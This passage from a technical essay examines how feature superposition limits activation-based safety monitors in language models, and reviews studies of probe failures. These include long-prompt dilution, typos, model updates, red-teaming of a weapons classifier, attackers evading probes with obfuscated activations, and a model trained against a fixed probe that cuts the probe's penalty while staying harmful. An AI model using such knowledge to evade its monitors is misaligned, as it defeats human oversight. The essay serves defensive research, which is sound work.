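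Similar splitting occurs in language models. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers studied sentences that mention two people and found that one yes-or-no property, the order of the names, was spread over at least ten entries. Each entry was active on a different group of prompts with no obvious meaning in common. Counting entries would therefore count this one feature at least ten times.

In a related failure called absorption, an entry for a broad property is inactive on inputs that a narrower entry covers. For example, an entry for cyberattacks might miss requests about ransomware because a ransomware entry is active instead. In SAEBench, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 entries to 65,000 made absorption worse for every design except one, so a bigger dictionary can be a less reliable basis for a monitor.

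Shi and colleagues report that the entries an SAE learns also depend on its random starting point, although some studies find that different runs agree on the broader subspaces. An entry in a small dictionary may split into several in a larger one.

Dictionaries can miss features as well as multiply them. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension, about the same ratio as for Llama's vocabulary. They trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 entries on these activations. Two common designs explained about 67 percent of the variation, but only three of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary.

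When some features were much more common than others, these designs recovered 7 to 9 percent of the directions, nearly all of them for common features. One other design recovered 99.9 percent in the first setting, so failure isn't inevitable. But a monitored property such as a request for help with a cyberattack is rare, and these dictionaries tended to miss rare features.

High scores on standard tests don't rule out such failures. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models with some directions held at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, on a test of how well a written description predicts when an entry is active. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a named concept with a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact without changing others.

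These SAEs weren't entirely random, since their other parameters were still trained on data. Makelov and colleagues found that a frozen dictionary did much worse than trained ones on a different task, controlling which of two names GPT-2 predicts. SAEs do learn something about a model, but a dictionary's size is not an estimate of m, even when the dictionary scores well.

### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

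The case for overcomplete representations began partly with neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

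Cammarata also reports that, among image networks that varied 300-fold in size, small ones had neurons for broad concepts, such as cars, and larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. The small networks fit into limited room this way instead of squeezing unrelated concepts together. If language models use the residual stream the same way, m could be much closer to d than the other estimates suggest.

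Other researchers have found similar order among neurons:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the specialised parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some truly had several.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.
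- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do.

The sparsity result looks weaker when measured more broadly. Tigges and colleagues did not test the part of their model that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18 percent of the active neurons, rather than 7.8 percent. In two other models built from specialised parts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens among those parts.

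Even if every neuron responded to only one feature, that would not show how crowded the residual stream is, because interference depends on the directions in which neurons write, not on what activates them. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular features rotated by 45 degrees relative to two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap. It is also possible for two neurons that each respond to a single feature to write along overlapping directions.

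The Welch argument applies to the neurons' output vectors regardless of what the neurons do. With 458,752 unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap must be at least about 1/64. Some of this overlap may be harmless because many neurons write the same thing. In principle, 112 neurons could share each of 4,096 perpendicular directions, and features would not interfere.

That arrangement would allow only 4,096 distinct functions, or twice as many if the two poles of each neuron have different functions. Llama 3 8B has 917,504 poles, close to the million features in the running example. If most poles have a function and even one in twenty of those functions is distinct, the residual stream carries about 46,000 features, or 11 per dimension. A neuron with two clean but different poles is also an antipodal pair, so the count of clean poles already includes one form of superposition.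 Clean neurons may therefore be evidence that the stream carries more features than it has dimensions.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects compression in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because the stream needs it much more and compression everywhere would create too much interference. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, also regards MLPs as fairly sparse already but expects the stream to need its own tool.

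A monitor could avoid some of the crowding by reading neurons directly. The model already computes a separate number for each of the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama 3 8B, so one neuron's activity cannot leak into the reading of another. Shone and Dunlap tested untrained detectors that read neurons chosen by what activated them and what they wrote. These detectors usually found harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

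But reading neurons doesn't remove interference that arose earlier. A neuron computes its activation from weighted sums of the residual stream, so overlapping features can change the activation before the monitor reads it. A layer's neurons also can't contain information about a token that the stream had already lost before entering that layer.

The advantage of monitoring neurons is that the model uses them too, so an attack that switches one off also changes what the model computes. But the model may have other ways to reach the same answer. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. An attacker might switch off the few neurons that a monitor reads while other neurons still represent the request.

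### Circles and helpful overlap

The counts so far assume that each feature has one direction. Some models represent the days of the week on a circle, which can count as seven features (3.5 per dimension), as two coordinates (one per dimension) or as a single two-dimensional feature. Shi and colleagues also mention a model that represents the number of characters in a line of text as a position along a curve, which an SAE can approximate with more and more entries.

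If the seven days were evenly spaced, neighbouring days would overlap by 0.62. That is much more than any coherence-based bound allows, but a probe for Tuesday with a threshold of 0.8 would still work perfectly when only one day is active.

It would fail if an input activated Monday and Wednesday together. Their directions sum to 1.25 times the direction for Tuesday, so even the best decoder could mistake the pair for a strong activation of Tuesday.

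Overlap can also improve readings when features often occur together. Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which correlated features help reconstruct each other. When space was limited, or when training penalised large weights, the networks arranged their features in clusters and circles like those in language models. Researchers who use an SAE to find a separate direction for each feature may mistake this useful arrangement for a failure.

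Suppose the directions for "Christmas" and "December" overlap by 0.4. If a sentence activates Christmas at only 0.4 but December at full strength, the Christmas probe reads 0.8 and passes a threshold of 0.5. Without the overlap, it would read 0.4 and miss the feature. Vompa points out that a model may also have to handle unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July". In that case, December doesn't raise the reading, so the probe misses a weak Christmas feature.

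Correlation also weakens the argument that a million features in 4,096 dimensions must interfere, because that argument assumes each feature can vary on its own. If the million values vary in at most 4,096 independent ways on ordinary text, linear probes can recover all of them exactly. An average-case count could then be far below m, and a monitor could work very well in ordinary use. But a sparse attacker can activate combinations of features that break those correlations.

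### Which limits apply to which estimates

Uncertainty about m affects some limits much more than others. It barely changes how many chosen features a sparse attacker needs. It also barely changes how many features must be active before some feature becomes unreadable to every linear probe, which stays near 66 with 4,096 dimensions. That number grows with √d, so it would be about 129 in a layer of 16,384 dimensions.

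A dense attacker benefits much more from a larger m. If the features have equal leverage, the amplification factor is 5.6 for 128,000 features, 15.6 for a million and 91 for 34 million. Cohen and Stemmer's theorem on repeated queries also depends on m, since it requires more than 163,840 features.

Even without an attacker, interference can be a problem if k is large enough. With 40 random features active at full strength, a threshold of 0.5 is about five standard deviations from zero. With 200, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.22, and about 1.2 percent of random inputs would cause a false alarm. A larger k also leaves a sparse decoder less margin. For k = 200 and m = 34 million, k ln(m/k) is about 2,400, so 4,096 dimensions are enough only if the unspecified constant multiplying it is below about 1.7.

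The table gives the earlier bounds for the different ways of counting, in a model the size of Llama 3 8B. Entries that involve chosen features or random inputs assume random directions.

| What counts as a feature | m | d | k | Limits that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts, no more than the dimensions | Up to 4,096 | 4,096 | Any | None, because every feature can have its own dimension |
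| Tokens at the input | 128,000 | 4,096 | 1 | Dense attacks gain a factor of 5.6. A single active feature gives a sparse attacker little to use |
| SAE entries, few active | 1 to 34 million | 4,096 | 10 to 20 | Seven or eight chosen features defeat a typical linear probe, but random inputs rarely do. Dense attacks gain a factor of 16 to 91 |
| SAE entries, many active | 1 to 34 million | 4,096 | 40 to 200 | The same, and from k = 66 linear probes cannot read every feature. Near k = 200, random inputs cause false alarms and sparse decoders may need more width |
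| Neurons, read from the stream | 458,752 | 4,096 | Tens of thousands | No decoder can always identify the active neurons |
| Neurons of one layer, read directly | 14,336 | 14,336 | Thousands | None between neurons, but interference in the stream can change their activations |

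## Tests of working monitors

Researchers have fixed several failures of working monitors without changing the monitored model, so the overlap between the model's features didn't make those failures inevitable. The fixes changed how a probe combines its readings, which token it reads or what data it is trained on. Other errors remain, and none of the studies below measured how many of them come from interference.

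### Long prompts

Kramár and colleagues needed probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that would work on prompts of up to a million tokens. Training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they trained most of their probes on short prompts and compared ways of combining the readings from different tokens:

- The mean linear probe averages its readings over the whole prompt.
- The moving-average probe is trained in the same way, but it keeps a running average that favours recent tokens and reports the highest value.
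- The attention probe passes each activation through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token.
- The windowed attention probe does this within windows of ten tokens and reports the highest window score.

The table gives error rates in percent. The last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which classified each prompt as an attack or not.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
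|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 0.5 |
| Moving average | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 13.6 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Windowed attention | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 0.7 |

The mean linear probe missed almost every long attack, and dilution is enough to explain this. A 100-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes about 0.01 percent of the average. The moving-average probe is also linear and reads the same layer, yet it missed only 1.7 percent of them, so the layer still contained a readable signal.

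Reporting the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt gives the probe many chances to cross the threshold by accident. The moving-average probe flagged 13.6 percent of long harmless prompts and 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Interference could cause some false alarms of this kind. In the running example, with 40 random features active at full strength, a reading passes 0.5 about once in five million tokens. Over 900,000 independent tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is 17 percent. With 20 active features, the chance is negligible. Kramár and colleagues didn't measure interference, so their results don't show whether it caused false alarms in Gemini.

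They chose the windowed attention probe for further tests and also combined it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged only the cases where the probe was uncertain, about 8 percent. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone and cost about one fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything, although the error bars were wide.

Attack prompts from automated red-teaming were harder to detect. The windowed probe missed 42 percent of them and Flash missed 21 percent. Flash's better result suggests that the prompts still contained usable evidence. But Flash reads the text with a whole network, which has far more computation and knowledge than a single probe, so the gap doesn't measure interference. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their improvements don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

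### A probe on every layer

Anthropic uses a linear probe as the first stage of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a probe that reads all the model's layers at every token, including the tokens of the model's answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

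The researchers ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. Red-teamers then spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts to defeat it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. None of their attacks worked on all eight.

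These results are for the probe and the second model together. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a probe alone, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming of Anthropic's systems. At a threshold that flagged 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations, about 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded. This almost matched the result from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The set of exchanges was fixed in advance, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

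Probes that read fewer layers did worse. Overlap might explain this if each layer has somewhat different interference, because combining layers would partly cancel the errors. In a model the size of Llama 3 8B, a probe on all 32 layers reads 131,072 numbers, compared with 4,096 for a single layer. But the layers add to a shared residual stream, which carries much of the interference from one layer to the next. Combining layers could also help even without overlap, because different layers compute different things.

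Some errors seem to come from how a probe learns. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes of this kind raised false alarms when harmless text contained sensitive biology terms. The training data included plenty of harmless biology, but the training method let a few high-scoring tokens determine the result. The probe had partly learned to detect vocabulary that often accompanies harmful requests.

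He and colleagues changed how probes were trained so that several stretches of text had to support an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, this raised the detection rate by 35.55 percent over earlier probes that read text as the model produces it. The improvement came from a different training objective on the same models, so at least some of the earlier probes' errors were not due to a limit of the representation.

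Their probes also worked better when they read the outputs of each layer's attention or MLP parts instead of the residual stream. Overlap between features could explain this, because those outputs contain only what one part of the layer has just computed, so fewer features may be active in them. The outputs might also represent harmful intent more strongly, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

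### Typing errors

Ordinary typing errors can disturb a probe more than they disturb the model it monitors. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, replaced letters in 100 prompts with their neighbours on the keyboard and compared the activations before and after. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, the activation at the altered token rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average. Its length barely changed, so the rotation moved it by 73 to 94 percent of its length. About ten tokens later, less than 15 percent of the effect remained.

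To measure the effect on a monitor, David and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise malicious prompts from Llama 3.1 8B's final-layer activations at the last token of the user's message. They used about 168,000 prompts from 29 public datasets. They then tested the probe on messages with about three added slips each, such as a typo in the last word or a period in place of a question mark. The table gives the percentage of malicious prompts detected at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

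| Probe | Clean prompts | Prompts with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean prompts | 97.4 | 85.4 |
| Also trained on typing errors | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Reads after a fixed suffix | 99.3 | 98.7 |

The method in the last row relies on the fact that the disturbance fades. The system adds about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message and reads the probe at the end of that text. It then discards this text, and the model answers the original message. This left a loss of 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 after training on typing errors.

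A nonlinear probe at the original position lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear one. Probes that combined readings from the whole message lost at most 0.5 points. But when typos were spread across half the content words, an attention probe lost 3.8 points, and a nonlinear probe that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8.

Overlap might contribute to these losses, because a misspelled word could activate spelling features that interfere with the probe. The model may also represent malicious intent less strongly at a token it hasn't yet interpreted, in which case even a probe without interference would give a low reading. The nonlinear probe's failure doesn't rule out interference, since that probe was trained on clean prompts and didn't search for the active features as a sparse decoder would. The suffix's effect is consistent with both explanations, because the suffix gives the model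 time to process the error and also makes the active features at the reading position more similar across prompts.

Changing the dataset reduced the probes' accuracy more than typing errors did. When David and colleagues tested probes on datasets left out of training, accuracy on clean prompts fell from over 99 percent to between 77 and 81 percent. The fixed suffix raised the linear probe's accuracy from 77.5 to 81.5 percent. Testing on familiar data can make a monitor look much more accurate than it would be on new kinds of prompts.

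### Rounding errors and model updates

Activations vary slightly even when the text is identical, because computers round numbers. The rounding depends on the number format and on how many requests a processor handles together (the batch size). *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested 768 probes on three models under three formats and three batch sizes. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not.

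At the end of the prompt, 0.076 percent of verdicts changed between two runs on the same input, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8 percent of verdicts changed, mostly because rounding had led the model to generate different text. Verdicts changed in 12.9 percent of cases where the texts differed, and in at most 0.15 percent of cases where the generated tokens matched at every checked position.

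The new errors and new correct answers nearly balanced, so much of this change did not show up in accuracy, which changed by only 0.31 points at the twentieth token. An operator who wants consistent decisions therefore has to compare verdicts one by one. Khatri notes that safety monitors may be more sensitive than these probes because the monitors perform harder tasks at low false-alarm rates.

We can't learn much about overlap from this result, because the disturbances were small. In the noisiest format, they moved the activation by about 1 percent of its length. For an activation with twenty nearly perpendicular features at full strength, a shift of this size could change the output of a probe of length one by at most 0.045.

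Changes to the model matter much more. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on two models, then modified the models while keeping the probes fixed. It measured AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Storing the weights less precisely rarely lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method. Drops of this size occurred in 57 percent of all tests of probes for personal information, but in only 8 percent for probes that told harmless requests from similar-looking unsafe ones.

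New probes trained on the changed activations recovered most of the lost performance. In a smaller set of tests, Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones without labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. The property was usually still readable, but its direction had moved. An operator who measured only the old probe's errors could mistake this shift for a loss of information.

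### Training a model against its monitor

A developer can also use a probe's output to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments that reward a model for activations on the harmless or honest side of a probe's threshold. Another term in the training objective keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

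When the probe stayed fixed, the model learned to reduce the probe's penalty to zero, but its responses to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful compliance fell substantially, while performance on general tests stayed close to the original model's. On a test of honesty under pressure, a reasoning model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of linear probes.

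The training also made some models more robust. Llama 3 8B trained with a group of nonlinear probes had lower harmfulness scores than the original safety-trained model under two standard attacks. A procedure that removes a model's tendency to refuse raised the original model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained with updated probes by −0.03 to +0.07. These models' answers were not always useful. They rarely refused openly, and often reinterpreted a harmful request as a harmless one or produced disrupted text. The attacks were not designed to defeat this defence.

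New linear probes could still detect the target property after training. For harmfulness, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. These are average-case results, so they don't show whether an attacker could hide the property from the new probes.

The fixed probe could have failed without any overlap between features. If the model's behaviour depends on several directions and the probe reads only one, training can change that direction and leave the others in place. There is also no evidence that updating the probe gave harmfulness or dishonesty a direction free from interference. The new probes were no more accurate than before, and the researchers didn't measure either property's leverage or its overlap with other features.

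*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers with full access could defeat activation monitors. Some probe designs were harder to defeat, and evading the monitors lowered the model's performance on a complex task.

### Separating the causes

A monitor's errors can come from overlapping feature directions, too little or unrepresentative training data, a probe that learned a correlate of the property, or a change in how the model represents its input. An error can have more than one of these causes, and the cause determines which fix is likely to work.

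The amount of data is the easiest cause to test, because researchers can add labels until performance levels off. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes for six safety tasks on 20 models, with between 32 and one million labels. They defined error as 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for a probe that guesses. For one task, telling true statements from false ones, the error of a probe on all layers of the Qwen2.5 models approximately followed

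E = F + (0.5 − F) · 3,400/(3,400 + L√N), with F = 0.15 N^(−0.22),

where L is the number of labels, N is the model's size in billions of parameters and F is the floor that remains with unlimited labels. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives a floor of about 0.10. With 1,000 labels the error is about 0.32, so most of it comes from a shortage of data. With 100,000 labels the error is close to the floor, and collecting more would hardly help.

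The measured error with a million labels fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. Larger models are usually wider, so less interference could explain part of the improvement. But larger models also learn more facts. A typical test pair concerned which branch of the armed forces a particular person served in, and a probe can't recover that if the model never learned it. Wu and Wei varied the size of whole models, so their results don't separate the effect of width from the effects of depth, training or knowledge.

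A monitor's low error on data like its training data also doesn't show that the training data are representative. The attention probe for Gemini handled long prompts well once its training included them, so the lack of such examples was enough to explain most of its earlier failures on long prompts. Accuracy on datasets left out of training is a broader test of whether the training data are representative.

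Researchers can test whether a probe has learned a correlate of the intended property by changing the correlate while keeping the property fixed, or the reverse. Wu and Wei test with pairs of texts that differ only in the words that determine the correct label. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes checks based on word frequency, shortened harmless requests and the length of standard templates. A probe that responds strongly to such details is probably not detecting the intended property.

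If a model's representation has changed, a new probe trained on the changed activations should recover the old performance, as happened in Duan's tests. If a new probe also fails, the property may be absent from the layer, or it may be present in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

Overlap makes three further predictions.

**Errors should follow measured overlaps.** A researcher could estimate the active features and use the reading equation to calculate how much each one contributes to a prompt's score. If overlap causes the misses, the monitored feature should be as strong on missed prompts as on detected ones, but the other features' total contribution should be more negative on the missed prompts. The test requires a dictionary with the right directions and an estimate of the monitored feature that doesn't depend on the probe.

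None of the monitor studies above made this comparison. Stevinson and colleagues made a related one, showing that attacks on image classifiers followed the overlaps between classes, but they studied the classifiers' own outputs rather than monitors.

**Sparse decoders should correct the errors.** Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues tested this most directly in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026). They generated artificial activations, trained probes on some combinations of features and tested them on combinations missing from the training data. With up to 500 features, linear probes were about 83 percent accurate on the new combinations. A sparse decoder that had to learn the directions reached about 92 percent, and one given the true directions about 97 percent.

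In these experiments, overlap makes a probe more likely to rely on learned correlates, because the probe may be unable to isolate the feature it is meant to detect. If feature 1 always occurs with feature 2 in training, a probe for feature 1 can use feature 2 as a signal. That signal becomes misleading when feature 1 occurs with feature 3 instead.

The sparse decoder's gain over linear probes almost disappeared on a real language model. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma 2 2B, linear probes were 95.62 percent accurate and the sparse decoder 95.79 percent. Interference may cause few errors on ordinary text, or the learned dictionary may have been too poor to remove it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark tests new combinations of features in natural text, so they couldn't repeat the harder part of their artificial test. The tasks covered subjects such as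 news topics and product reviews, not safety.

**Errors should increase as width shrinks.** The cleanest test would be to train several language models that differ only in width, then train the same kind of monitor on each. Stevinson and colleagues varied the width of one layer in image classifiers, and accuracy under attack barely changed. Wu and Wei's comparison across model sizes is the nearest equivalent for monitors on language models.

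A test that takes less work would use a single model and compress its activations at random before training the probe. Halving the number of dimensions should increase typical interference by a factor of about 1.4. If the probe's errors barely changed, interference probably wouldn't be the cause of most of them, at least on the inputs tested. To measure robustness against an attacker as well, the test would have to include new attacks on each compressed version.
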